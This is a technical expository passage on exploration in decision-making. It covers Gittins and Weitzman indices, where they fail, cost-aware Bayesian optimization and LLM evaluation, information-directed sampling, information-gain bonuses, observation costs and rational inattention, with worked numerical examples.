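Suppose first that a golfer has a single ball. A sponsor offers a prize for sinking it, and the golfer may give up at any time. The fair prize for a position is the smallest one that makes another stroke worthwhile, so a golfer offered exactly that prize expects to break even. If the ball later lands somewhere so bad that the prize no longer justifies another stroke, the sponsor raises it to the fair prize for the new position. If the ball lands somewhere better, the prize stays the same. The prize therefore never falls, and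 a golfer who keeps playing until the ball goes in breaks even on average.

When there are several balls, each has its own prize, and the golfer wins the prize on the ball he sinks. Because the sponsor sets every prize so that no strategy makes an expected profit, any strategy's expected cost is at least its expected prize.

Suppose the golfer always hits the ball with the lowest current prize. He breaks even on average, because a ball that lands well keeps the same prize, so it is still the lowest and he keeps hitting it. He also wins the smallest prize possible. Imagine that chance has settled in advance where every stroke on every ball will land, so that each ball has a fixed final prize, the one it will carry when it drops into the hole. When the golfer sinks a ball, all the others already carry prizes at least as large, and those prizes can only rise, so sinking a different ball could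 not have won him less. Every strategy costs at least as much on average as it wins. This one wins the least and costs only what it wins, so no other strategy can cost less on average.

In Weber's illustration, the fair prizes for the first ball's successive positions are 3.0, 2.5 and 4.0, so it carries prizes of 3.0, 3.0 and 4.0. The second ball carries 3.2, 3.5 and 4.2. The golfer hits the first ball twice, then the second twice, then returns to the first.

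Golf becomes a bandit problem if rewards count as negative costs and each stroke sinks its ball with probability 1 − γ. The expected total up to the end of the game then equals the discounted total, and the ball with the lowest fair prize is the option with the highest index. The proof needs its assumptions when it settles the random outcome of every stroke in advance, because this works only if a ball's path doesn't depend on when the golfer plays it or on what happens to the other balls.

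### Pandora's box

The same idea applies when the agent pays a fee to look instead of giving up reward. Martin Weitzman posed and solved this problem in 1979. In it, Pandora has several closed boxes, each with a known opening cost and a prize whose distribution she knows. She may open the boxes in any order and stop at any time, and she keeps the best prize she found. House hunting and job search have this form.

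Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, work through a small case. One box is already open and contains 10. Box 1 costs 1 to open and contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Box 2 also costs 1 and contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. The agent can still take the 10 after opening another box, so opening box 1 and then stopping is worth 11, and opening box 2 and then stopping is worth 10.6. Both are better than taking the 10 immediately, even though the closed boxes on their own would be worth only 6 and 2.6 after the cost.

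With one-step lookahead, she chooses the box that would be best if it were the last one she could open, so she starts with box 1. Opening box 1 first, then box 2 if box 1 is empty, is worth 11.3. Starting with box 2 and opening box 1 only if box 2 is empty is worth 11.4. The table gives her net reward in the four possible cases.

| Contents of the closed boxes | Probability | Box 1 first | Box 2 first |
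|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 18 | 0.1 | 13 | 17 |
| 14 and nothing | 0.4 | 13 | 12 |
| Nothing and 18 | 0.1 | 16 | 17 |
| Both empty | 0.4 | 8 | 8 |

Opening box 1 first often saves a fee, but if she finds 14, she stops searching before she discovers the 18. One-step lookahead misses this because it leaves out what she could still do afterwards. The loss here is only 0.1, but Scully and Terenin note that it can be arbitrarily large in other cases.

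Weitzman's rule gives the better order without comparing plans. The index of a closed box is the prize in hand at which opening the box would just break even. For box 1, solving 1/2 × (14 − g) = 1 gives g = 12. For box 2, solving 1/5 × (18 − g) = 1 gives g = 13. The index of an open box is its contents. Pandora always chooses the box with the highest index, so she opens box 2 first, then box 1 if box 2 is empty, and keeps the 10 if both are empty. This is the Gittins rule applied to boxes. In the golf version, the first stroke on a ball opens its box, and the second takes the prize and ends the game.

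One-step lookahead and Weitzman's rule agree on when to stop, because a box's index is above the best prize found so far exactly when the expected improvement from opening the box exceeds its cost. They differ only in the order they open the boxes.

The index is also optimal in several more complex versions of the problem. A box may need two paid inspections, the first of which reveals only a label. Pandora may want several prizes instead of one. New options may arrive over time, as jobs do at a server, as long as they arrive at random at a steady rate. For jobs of known length, the index rule is to work on the job with the least time remaining, which minimizes the average delay.

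### Where the theorem stops

Scully and Terenin call the theorem fragile, and fairly ordinary changes to the problem break it.

Options may be correlated, so using one can reveal something about another. The two-option example can be extended with a third option that always gives a reward of 5.9 and reveals whether the unknown option is the good one. With γ = 0.95, the indices are 6.9 for the unknown option, 6 for the known one and 5.9 for the third. The index rule tries the unknown option, for a total of 122.6. Taking the third option for one round reveals the same fact but gives up only 0.1 of reward instead of 5, which raises the total to 127.5. An index computed from the third option alone can't include this benefit, because the benefit arises in a different option. No other way of computing an index from each option alone would solve the problem. *The Staged Pandora's Box* (Vu, Choi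 and colleagues, 2026) constructs two problems in which each option, considered by itself, has the same costs and probabilities in both, but the best first action differs. A rule that looks at the options one at a time must act identically in both problems, so it is wrong in at least one.

Options may change while the agent isn't using them. If one option gives a reward of 10 once, and another gives 9 once but expires after the current round, their indices are 10 and 9, so the index rule takes the 10 and loses the 9. Taking them in the other order yields both. A fixed last round has a similar effect, since the time left shrinks for every option, used or not. Researchers call such problems restless bandits. Peter Whittle extended the index to them in 1988. The Whittle index gives a good policy under certain conditions, but its guarantees are mostly much weaker than optimality.

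Switching costs violate the requirement that a reward depend only on the option in use. Suppose that each time an agent switches between the known and the unknown option, this reduces its reward by 2, with γ = 0.95. If the agent starts at the known option, it gets 120 by staying and an expected 118.9 by trying the other, because it will probably have to switch back and lose another 2. If it starts at the unknown option, it gets an expected 120.9 by trying it and 118 by leaving at once. The right choice therefore depends on where the agent starts, even though its beliefs are the same in both cases.

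Weitzman's rule also assumes that Pandora must open a box before she can take it. If she may take a box unopened, box 1 offers her an expected 7 for no fee. Opening it is worth 6 plus half the value of her best alternative. She should take it unopened if the alternative is worth less than 2, open it if the alternative is worth between 2 and 12, and leave box 1 alone if the alternative is worth more than 12. Her best action on box 1 now depends on the other boxes. Finding the best plan for many boxes of this kind is NP-hard, so no one knows an efficient method that works in every case, and most experts believe that none exists.

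If Pandora may take a box without opening it, each unopened box is a small MDP, since it offers a choice of actions. The index is still optimal for a collection of MDPs if every state of each MDP has one action that is best regardless of what the outside alternatives are worth. Few problems meet this condition. A general MDP may not have separate options at all. For example, an agent in a maze has one position, and every step changes where all its other actions would lead.

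These exceptions cover most of reinforcement learning, so the index is exactly optimal only for a narrow class of problems. Scully and Terenin argue that comparing an uncertain option with an equivalent sure one is often still sensible when it isn't optimal. For example, all the known near-optimal algorithms for problems with optional inspection use the index as a component. Researchers have also proved regret bounds for index strategies without assuming a prior.

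### Tuning expensive systems

The clearest test of this argument is Bayesian optimization, which finds the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. For example, an engineer may want to find the training settings that give a model the lowest error, and each attempt may take hours. The optimizer keeps a probabilistic model of the function, updates it after every attempt and uses it to choose the next input. If each attempt has a price and only the best result counts, this is the Pandora's box problem with a box for every possible setting. Similar settings give similar results, so the boxes are correlated and Weitzman's theorem doesn't apply.

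A method from 2024 uses the index anyway and recomputes it for every setting after each attempt. The method therefore accounts for what past attempts revealed about other settings, but not for what the next attempt will reveal about them. Scully and Terenin report that it matched or beat most alternatives on standard test functions.

The index also provides a stopping rule, which *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) develops and tests. The optimizer stops when no untried setting has an index better than the best result so far, or equivalently, when no further attempt has an expected improvement greater than its cost. The rule requires an exchange rate between cost and quality. For instance, someone willing to spend 1,000 seconds to gain 0.01 in accuracy values a second at 0.00001 of accuracy. The measure of success is the shortfall from the best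 possible result plus the total cost of the attempts.

Xie and colleagues proved that, in expectation, their rule does no worse on this measure than stopping after the first attempt. The proof covers choosing the next setting either by the index or by expected improvement divided by cost. This is a weak guarantee, but in the experiments many other combinations of a selection rule and a stopping rule did worse than stopping after the first attempt.

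The main experiment compared seven stopping rules for tuning neural networks on 35 datasets, at three exchange rates. The index-based rule came in the top three on 21 to 28 of the datasets, depending on the exchange rate and the selection method, compared with 15 expected by chance. It came first on 7 to 14, compared with 5 by chance. In a check on six datasets, it stopped before the limit of 200 attempts in 584 of 600 trials, but it often failed to stop in time when the optimizer chose settings by Thompson sampling instead. In a search over network sizes for three image datasets, two crude rules had lower average losses than the index-based rule on two of the three. One of them stops when the best result has not changed for five attempts.

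### Candidates that reveal themselves in stages

An engineer can learn from a partial training run, pause it at a checkpoint, work on another candidate and come back later. Vu and colleagues extend Weitzman's rule to such cases, including those where some intermediate results are usable and others are only informative. They prove that the index rule is exactly optimal if the candidates are independent.

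In one of their examples, a searcher already has a result worth 1/2. A candidate's first stage costs 1/8 and reveals a score U, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The second stage costs 1/4 and reveals a score of 1 − U. She may keep either score. The expected improvement from the first stage is 1/8, the same as its cost, so one-step lookahead shows no net gain. But a low first score guarantees a high second one, and if U is below 1/4, the second score exceeds 1/2 by more than the second stage costs. This raises the expected value of the search to 17/32. The index of the first stage is about 0.544, which is above 1/2, so a searcher following the index rule begins the search.

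If the candidates share information, the rule can lose value, but Vu and colleagues show that the loss is at most 2Hε, where H is the total number of stages left and ε limits how much one observation is expected to change the values of the other candidates. With 20 stages left and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04. The limit ε has to hold after every possible sequence of observations, even very unlikely ones, which is hard to verify for a realistic model. The numerical checks used two candidates with known probabilities, and Vu and colleagues do not claim that the method tunes real systems better than existing methods do.

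### Choosing among language models

Using a language model for a task requires choosing a model, a prompt and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Running every combination on every question of a benchmark is expensive. Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, treat each combination as an option and each batch of questions as one use of that option. Their method, GittinsEval, keeps an estimate of each combination's average score and runs the next batch on the combination with the highest Gittins index.

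The index is the estimated score plus an adjustment that depends on the price of a batch and on how many batches the combination has already had, but not on the score. GittinsEval can therefore compute all the adjustments in advance and look them up. It stops when the highest index belongs to a combination that has answered every question.

The optimality theorem covers this procedure only if the user must choose a fully evaluated combination, but in practice users can choose a partly evaluated one. GittinsEval therefore uses a separate rule for recommendations, which subtracts one standard deviation from each estimated score. Uncertainty thus makes a combination less likely to be recommended, even though it can make the combination more likely to be tested next.

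The tests replayed recorded answers. One benchmark of school mathematics problems had 122 combinations and 1,000 questions, or 122,000 possible evaluations. Another test covered the 57 subjects of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, with 1,500 combinations for each subject. GittinsEval often recommended a combination very close to the best after spending 1% to 2% of the cost of a full evaluation, and its stopping rule usually ended the evaluation at 1% to 10%. On the mathematics benchmark, 1% of the evaluations is an average of about ten questions per combination.

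GittinsEval clearly outperformed Bayesian optimization when there were few combinations and many questions. The index-based optimizer ran each combination it selected on the whole benchmark, so 1% of the budget covered only one of the 122 combinations. On MMLU subjects with few questions, Bayesian optimization sometimes did better. GittinsEval also treats all combinations as independent, although many share a model or a prompt, so it ignores what one combination's results suggest about another's.

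The savings may be somewhat smaller in practice. The version of GittinsEval that generally did best started from a prior based on average scores in the same recorded answers, which a new user would not have. The experimenters also used trials on these benchmarks to help choose the exchange rate between cost and quality, which affects when the method stops.

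## The case for weighing regret against information at each step

An index rule scores each option separately, so it misses the value of what one option reveals about another. For example, an option might give a reward of 5.9 every round and also reveal whether the unknown option is the good one. Planning over beliefs accounts for this information, but the plan is usually too hard to compute. Information-directed sampling (IDS) weighs expected regret against expected information about the best action. It looks only one round ahead, but it counts what each action reveals about the others.

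In *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2017) propose this rule as a substitute for the full plan. They prove an upper bound on its total regret but don't claim that it is optimal. The rule ignores how many rounds remain. They argue that when many remain, the Bayes-optimal choice at a given belief hardly changes from one round to the next, so a rule that depends only on the belief should lose little.

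### Optimism and Thompson sampling

Russo and Van Roy designed IDS to improve on two popular rules. The first is optimism. For each action, the agent computes the highest average reward that is still plausible, called the upper confidence bound, and takes the action with the highest bound. If that action's rewards turn out to be low, its bound falls and the agent switches to another. In the two-option example, the unknown option could plausibly yield 10, so an optimistic agent tries it in the first round.

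The second rule is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one world from its posterior and acts as if that world were true. It therefore takes each action with the probability that the action is best. In the two-option example, it tries the unknown option with probability 0.1 in each round until it has tried that option once.

Both rules are quick to compute and have good guarantees in many bandits, but an agent following either one never takes an action that it knows isn't the best. The option that pays 5.9 is always worse than the known option, so the agent never chooses it and can learn about the unknown option only by trying the unknown option itself.

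### The information ratio

Let Δ(a) be the expected regret of action a in the present round, and let A* be the action that is truly best, which the agent doesn't know. The agent's uncertainty about A* is the entropy H(A*) = −Σ p ln p, where p runs over the probabilities that each action is best. The information gain g(a) is the mutual information between A* and what the agent will observe after taking a, or equivalently the amount by which it expects H(A*) to fall. If the agent chooses its action at random with probabilities π, then Δ(π) and g(π) are the averages of these quantities. The information ratio is

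Ψ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π),

and an agent using IDS chooses the π that makes it smallest.

In the two-option example, the known option has an expected regret of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and yields no information. The unknown option has an expected regret of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and removes all the uncertainty, which is 0.325 nats. If the agent tries the unknown option with probability q, the ratio is

(0.4 + 5q)² / 0.325q,

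which is smallest at q = 0.4/5 = 0.08. The figure of 0.325 has no effect on this answer, because it multiplies the ratio by the same factor for every q.

With IDS, the probability of trying the unknown option depends on the stakes. Suppose the option would yield 6.01 in the better world instead of 10. Thompson sampling would still try it with probability 0.1, risking 6 for a gain of 0.01 a round, while the probability under IDS falls to about 0.0002. IDS accounts for the stakes through the regret, since the amount of information doesn't measure them.

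Adding the option with a reward of 5.9 changes the choice. This option yields 0.325 nats, the same as the unknown option, with an expected regret of 0.5. Its ratio is 0.77, compared with 24.6 for the best mixture of the other two options. An agent using IDS therefore takes the 5.9 option with certainty, learns which option is best and chooses that one from then on.

### Why the agent mixes two actions

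A Bayes-optimal agent never needs to choose at random, but Russo and Van Roy show why a rule that ignores the horizon does. Suppose one coin is known to win half the time, and another wins either 3/4 or 1/4 of the time. If a deterministic rule picks the known coin at some belief, the agent learns nothing, so its belief stays the same and it picks that coin forever. A deterministic rule that never gets stuck this way has to keep flipping the other coin even when the evidence against it is overwhelming. Either way, there is a prior for which regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A random rule can keep testing the other coin, but less and less often.

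The agent never has to mix more than two actions, however many it has. Each action can be drawn as a point on a graph, with expected regret on the horizontal axis and information gain on the vertical axis. Mixtures of actions fill the polygon spanned by these points. For any given regret, more information means a lower ratio, so the best mixture lies on the polygon's upper boundary. Every point on that boundary is either a single action or a mixture of two. A program can therefore find the best probability for each pair of actions and keep the mixture with the lowest ratio.

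### The cost of ignoring the horizon

A Bayes-optimal agent tries the unknown option immediately if there are at least 14 rounds, and never tries it otherwise. IDS tries it with probability 0.08 and Thompson sampling with probability 0.1, whether there are five rounds or a million. The table gives the expected total regret in the two-option example.

| Rounds | Never try | Try in the first round | IDS | Thompson sampling |
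|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 14 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 40.0 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

With five rounds, IDS explores too much, and with 100 it delays too long. It does slightly worse than Thompson sampling over 100 rounds, because minimizing the ratio in each round doesn't minimize total regret. But its regret never goes far above 10, whatever the horizon.

### The regret bound

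The bound follows from the definition of the ratio in a few steps. In round t, the expected regret is Δₜ = √(Ψₜ gₜ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these square roots is at most the square root of the sum of the Ψₜ times the sum of the gₜ. The information gains add up to at most H(A*) on average, because the agent can't learn more about the best action than it was missing at the start. If Ψ̄ is the average expected information ratio over T rounds, then

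expected total regret ≤ √( Ψ̄ × H(A*) × T ).

In the two-option example, this is at most √(8T), which is 10.6 for 14 rounds and 28.3 for 100. The actual figures in the table are 6.9 and 10.

The inequality holds however the agent acts, so the agent can limit its regret by keeping its information ratio low. This justifies the rule and explains why the ratio squares Δ. If the agent minimized Δ/g instead in the two-option example, it would always try the unknown option immediately, even with only one round left.

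Russo and Van Roy show that when rewards vary by at most 1, the information ratio of IDS is at most K/2 with K actions. The bound is d/2 if each action's average reward is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights, and 1/2 if every action reveals what all the others would have earned. A problem with thousands of actions but only five features therefore has a ratio of at most 2.5.

These regret bounds had already been proved for Thompson sampling. IDS inherits them because it chooses the lowest ratio, so they don't show that IDS is better than Thompson sampling. The case for preferring IDS rests on particular problems and simulations.

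### Information about what?

The clearest such problem has 100 ordinary actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The agent initially considers each equally likely to be the good one. There is also a revealing action, whose reward is 1/(2θ) if the good action is number θ. This is never more than 1/2, so the revealing action is never the best, but its reward identifies the good action. Thompson sampling and optimism test the ordinary actions one at a time and fail 49.5 times on average before finding the good one. An agent using IDS takes the revealing action once, at an expected regret of 0.97, and then takes the good action every time.

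Russo and Van Roy admit that this example is somewhat contrived and add a more natural one. Suppose one of 1,024 ingredients works. The agent can test one ingredient for a reward of 1 if it works, or a blend of m ingredients for a reward of 1/m if the blend contains the right one. Any test of ingredients still in contention has the same expected reward. An agent using Thompson sampling or optimism tests one ingredient at a time, because only a single ingredient can be the best action, so it may need over a thousand rounds. An agent using IDS blends half of the remaining candidates each time and finds the right ingredient in ten rounds.

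IDS measures only information about which action is best. Suppose a shop can display any selection of its products, and a customer picks her favorite from those on display. The shop earns 1 if the product is her first choice overall, 1/2 if it is her second, 1/3 if it is her third, and so on. The shop should always display everything. But an agent that values information about her whole ranking may hide her favorite to find out what she likes second best, then hide that as well. An agent using IDS has nothing to learn here, since it already knows that displaying everything is best.

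An observation may be worthless by itself but useful in combination with others. An alternative rule called the knowledge gradient doesn't account for this, because it uses the value of information for a single observation, meaning how much that observation improves the next decision. In the example with the two coins, suppose the agent gives the uncertain coin a probability of at most 1/4 of being the good one. A single win raises that coin's estimated chance of winning to at most 1/2, which doesn't make it better than the known coin. The knowledge gradient therefore assigns a flip zero value, and an agent using it never flips the uncertain coin. The mutual information is positive, so an agent using IDS sometimes flips the coin and can accumulate the evidence it needs.

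### Tests on standard bandits

Russo and Van Roy also tested IDS on ordinary bandits, where the older rules already work well. The table gives average total regret. The first two problems have ten independent arms and run for 1,000 rounds. The third has 30 actions that share five features and runs for 250 rounds. Bayes-UCB is an optimistic rule that takes its bounds from the posterior. KG* is a version of the knowledge gradient that considers repeating an action several times. In the last two problems, IDS used a simpler measure of information based on variances.

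| Rule | Arms that win or lose | Arms with Gaussian rewards | Actions with shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 18.0 | 58.4 | 29.2 |
| Bayes-UCB | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 65.5 | 33.2 |
| KG* | 18.4 | 50.3 | 30.0 |

IDS beat Thompson sampling and Bayes-UCB on all three problems. KG*, which knows the number of rounds, did about as well as IDS on two and better on the other. When rewards were Gaussian, an optimistic rule with a constant tuned to each problem also beat IDS, with an average regret of 53.8. But in the worst 5% of runs with Gaussian rewards, IDS had a regret of at least 158, compared with about 127 for Thompson sampling. For the first problem, the general bound is about 107, six times the measured regret.

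IDS also takes more computation. In a bandit problem with ten arms and win-or-lose outcomes, each decision took about 11 milliseconds, over 400 times as long as with Thompson sampling. In larger problems, the agent has to estimate regrets and information gains from samples of its posterior, which introduces errors. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi, 2026) covers interventions in a system with a known causal structure, where the outcome of one intervention helps to predict others. Its regret bound adds a term for the sampling error to the usual bound.

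### Adding a discount factor

Hirling and colleagues bring the horizon back into the rule. They replace the information gain g with

I = (1 − γ)H + γg,

where H is the agent's current uncertainty about which world it is in. If γ is close to 0, I is almost the same for every action, so the agent simply minimizes its immediate regret. If γ is close to 1, I is almost equal to g. They also replace the square with an adjustable exponent, so the agent minimizes Δ^(1/α) / I^(1/α − 1). Setting α = 1/2 gives the usual squared regret, α = 1 gives a greedy agent, and as α approaches 0 the agent minimizes the plain ratio Δ/I.

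In the two-option example with α = 1/2, the agent tries the unknown option with probability 0.08 − 2(1 − γ)/γ, or never if this is negative. At γ = 0.99 the probability is about 0.06. At γ = 0.95 the agent never tries it, although trying it is optimal for any γ above 0.926. As α approaches 0, the rule switches from never trying the option to always trying it at this same threshold, so it matches the Bayes-optimal policy in this example.

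IDS does not always match the optimal policy. Hirling and colleagues compared it with exact optimal policies for two coins. If the coins are symmetric, so a flip of either is equally informative, IDS is optimal for every α. If one coin is known to be fair, IDS explores too little, though less so as α approaches 0. Its regret still grows with the logarithm of the effective horizon, as the optimal policy's does. For other pairs of coins, values of α near 0 usually did better than 1/2 but sometimes led to too much exploration. The best α depends on the coins and on γ, so it needs tuning.

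### From bandits to MDPs

In an MDP with several states, a single action may reveal little, and its regret depends on what the agent does afterwards. Hao and Lattimore, in *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, therefore apply the ratio to whole episodes. The agent chooses a policy, follows it for a fixed number of steps and returns to the start. The numerator is the squared expected regret of the episode, and the denominator is the information that the episode is expected to yield about the entire environment. With S states, A actions, M steps per episode and L episodes, they prove that the expected regret is at most

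√( 8 S³ A² M⁴ L log(SLM) ).

The bound grows with the square root of L, which is as good as in bandits, but its other factors are large. With five states, two actions and ten steps, an agent has to complete about eight million episodes before the bound falls below the largest possible regret. Hao and Lattimore acknowledge that the bound isn't the best possible. They reduce S³ to S² by having the agent learn only a compressed version of the environment.

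Minimizing the ratio is also hard. The agent may still need to mix only two policies, but even this small problem has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) deterministic policies to search. Hao and Lattimore avoid the search by having the agent maximize a sum instead of minimizing a ratio. The sum is its expected reward plus λ times the information gain. They prove that this is equivalent to planning on the average model with a bonus added to each reward. The bonus is λ times the average divergence between the transition probabilities in a possible world and those in the average model. Any standard MDP method can then find the policy.

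This version keeps nearly the same regret bound, but only with the right λ, which grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Choosing λ therefore requires knowing roughly how many episodes there will be, while using the ratio does not.

### Guarantees that don't rely on the prior

All these bounds average regret over the prior, so they don't protect an agent whose prior is wrong. *Optimistic Information-Directed Sampling* (Neu, Papini and Schwartz, 2024) gives a separate guarantee for each possible model. It covers bandits in which the agent sees some context before each choice and one of N candidate models is true.

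The agent starts with any weights on the N models. After each round, it updates them almost as Bayes' rule requires, but gives some extra weight to models in which the best available action would do very well. It then calculates regret and information from these optimistic weights instead of a true posterior. If the true world offers more reward than the weights suggest, the agent will underestimate its regret and explore too little. The extra weight limits how often this happens by keeping the agent from dismissing a good world too early.

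With K actions, N candidate models, losses between 0 and 1 and equal starting weights, the expected regret over T rounds is at most √((320K + 21) T log N), whichever model is true. The rate is the best possible in the worst case, but the constants are large. With ten actions and 1,000 models, the bound is uninformative for about the first 22,000 rounds. Neu and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on the total loss of the best policy instead of on T. If the best policy never incurs a loss, regret stops growing. The true model must be among the candidates, so the agent still needs some correct knowledge at the start.

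*Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (Schwartz, Flynn and Neu, 2025) extends the method to problems with many features, of which only a few affect the reward. Earlier algorithms with worst-case guarantees mostly did well with either plenty of data or very little, but not both. The new algorithm has a nearly optimal regret rate in both cases and doesn't have to be given the number of rounds. However, it must be given the number of features that matter, and its guarantee for scarce data requires an additional condition on the best actions.

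### Information gain as a bonus

A simpler and more common approach is to add the expected information gain to the reward with a fixed weight, a technique used in deep reinforcement learning since the VIME algorithm in 2016. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) explain that an agent given a bonus whenever its predictions fail may spend forever watching something random, which it can never learn to predict. Information gain avoids this problem because it counts only the uncertainty that more data would remove. Caron and colleagues prove that a bonus of this kind goes to zero as the agent becomes certain how the environment works, so it eventually stops distracting the agent from its task.

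However, the bonus can disappear too soon. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) compares how fast it shrinks with how fast the agent's estimates improve. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions by the sum of their expected reward and expected information. After N tries of an action, the agent's error about the value of what follows is typically proportional to 1/√N, but the information from another try is proportional to 1/N, so the bonus shrinks faster than the error.

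As a coin with an unknown bias is flipped repeatedly, the information gained from each flip shrinks faster than the error in the coin's estimated chance of heads. If the coin is in fact fair, then after 100 flips the typical error is about 0.05, and another flip gives about 0.005 nats of information. After 10,000 flips, the error is 10 times smaller, at about 0.005, but the information from another flip is 100 times smaller, at about 0.00005 nats.

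An information bonus of order 1/N can make an agent abandon the best action permanently. Suppose bad luck makes the agent underestimate that action by an amount of order 1/√N after N tries. The bonus should offset this error so that the agent keeps trying the action, but with any fixed weight it eventually becomes too small. The agent then switches to another action and, without new data on the best one, never corrects its estimate. Kandemir and Çelikok construct an MDP with four states and two actions in which this happens with probability at least 1/24, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The usual form of active inference chooses actions partly at random, so the agent never gives up on any action completely. But it also keeps taking bad actions at a steady rate, so its regret grows just as fast.

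IDS avoids this mismatch by squaring the regret, which turns a regret of order 1/√N into 1/N, the same order as the information gain. Hao and Lattimore's bonus avoids the mismatch by increasing λ with the square root of the number of episodes. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that a bonus proportional to information gain needs a weight that grows at least this fast to keep regret near the square-root rate, unless the agent starts with a very optimistic prior.

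One solution uses the square root of the information gain. By Pinsker's inequality, if two beliefs about the next state differ by D nats, the expected values they imply differ by at most √(D/2) times the range of possible values. The square root of the information gain, multiplied by this range and a logarithmic factor, is therefore large enough to cover the likely error, apart from a small correction. Regret then grows with the square root of the number of steps.

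If the reward function is fixed, the repaired bonus still has no advantage over established methods. Kandemir and Çelikok compare it with Bayes-UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm that estimates uncertainty only in an action's value. The regret bound for the repaired bonus is larger by a factor of up to the square root of the number of possible next states, because the bonus covers errors in the whole distribution of next states, including errors that don't affect the value.

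That extra coverage is useful if the goals change in response to the agent's data, as they might when an adversary or the agent itself chooses them. Bayes-UCBVI is reliable for any goal fixed in advance, but someone who has seen the data can pick a goal for which its estimates are wrong. Its regret over L episodes can then reach the order of L/ln L, which is almost proportional to L. The repaired bonus, used with a uniform prior, covers every goal at once and keeps regret near the order of S√L, where S is the number of states. The two agents also have different priors, so the bonus may not explain all of the difference in regret. Older methods that bound the error in the whole distribution of next states, without measuring information, can also handle changing goals.

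## The case for counting the cost of attention

The methods described so far, including IDS, count the reward an agent gives up to get an observation, but they assume that using the observation costs nothing. The theory of rational inattention assigns a cost to using it as well.

The cost of attention is separate from any fee for the observation itself. When a doctor orders a blood test, someone pays for the test and the doctor gets the complete result. Rational inattention concerns the next step, when the doctor has a thick file and must decide how closely to read it.

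### Fees for observing

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that earn a reward in every round but see it only if they pay a fee, c. Rewards the agent doesn't see still count towards its total. Such a fee arises when someone has to judge each action by hand, or when it takes an expensive medical test to find out how a patient is doing.

In the two-option example with 14 rounds, trying the unknown option raises expected reward by only 0.2 before the fee, so it isn't worth trying if the fee is higher than that. An agent that tries it without paying the fee loses 5 in expected reward and learns nothing.

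Fees matter most when two arms have nearly equal average rewards. If the averages differ by a small amount Δ, telling the arms apart takes roughly 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each observation loses at most Δ, so the agent loses about 1/Δ in total. With a fee of c per observation, it loses about c/Δ². If it doesn't investigate and uses the wrong arm for n rounds, it loses nΔ. The worst gap is the one at which investigating and not investigating lose the same amount. Setting nΔ equal to 1/Δ gives a loss proportional to n^(1/2), and setting it equal to c/Δ² gives n^(2/3), the rate that Krueger and colleagues report for this problem. Over 10,000 rounds, these are 100 and 464, leaving constants aside.

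The usual exploration rules don't work for deciding when an agent should observe a reward at cost c. Optimism and Thompson sampling rule out any action known to be worse than another, and using an arm and observing its reward is always worse by c than using the same arm without observing, so they never observe. A rule that values one observation at a time, like the simple knowledge gradient, often stops observing too early. An optimal agent observes for some number of rounds and then stops for good, because in a round without observation it learns nothing and has fewer rounds left in which to use new information.

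Krueger and colleagues propose a heuristic that estimates how many consecutive observations it would take to change which arm the agent rates best. The agent requests an observation only if the total fee for that many observations is less than a set multiple of the regret it expects from committing now. In simulations with fees of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the alternatives, but its performance was less affected by the change in fee.

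In an MDP, some rewards aren't worth observing, however small the cost. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing the reward for being there can't change a decision. The agent can also learn how its actions change its state at no cost, then use that knowledge to decide which rewards to observe. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) relates the problem to Bayes-adaptive MDPs.

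Other researchers attach a cost to observing the state. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) designed an agent that maximizes its rewards minus its observation costs. It learned about as fast as standard methods and ended up with more reward after costs. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) points out that such costs fit into the ordinary framework if each action is split into two versions, one with an observation and its cost and one without.

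Measuring can also do harm later. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider a health app that can survey its users to find out how they are, but the survey may make later outcomes worse. They prove that measuring can still raise the value of the best policy.

In some problems, an agent can find the best policy only by making observations that carry a penalty, even though that policy never makes them. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) includes a task in which the agent sees its rewards only after raising a monitor to the top level, and each step up carries a penalty. An agent that already knew the rewards would not raise the monitor.

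Other rewards stay hidden no matter what the agent does to observe them. In an example from *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), one path leads to gold and another to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see what the second path yielded. After enough exploration, the agent assumes the worst about whatever it still can't see, so it takes the gold.

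### Choosing what to notice

The economist Christopher Sims introduced rational inattention to explain why people respond slowly and imperfectly to available information. In his model, the agent may choose any signal about the world, however detailed or noisy, and then takes the action with the highest expected reward given that signal. The model subtracts from the agent's reward λ times the mutual information between the signal and the world, where λ is in units of reward per nat.

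Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, solved this problem for a choice among a finite number of actions. They first show that an optimal agent never uses two different signals that lead to the same action, because it would be paying for a distinction that it doesn't act on. Each signal therefore amounts to a recommendation. If the actions' true payoffs are v₁, v₂ and so on, the agent takes action i with probability

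P(i | v) = pᵢ e^(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ pⱼ e^(vⱼ/λ).

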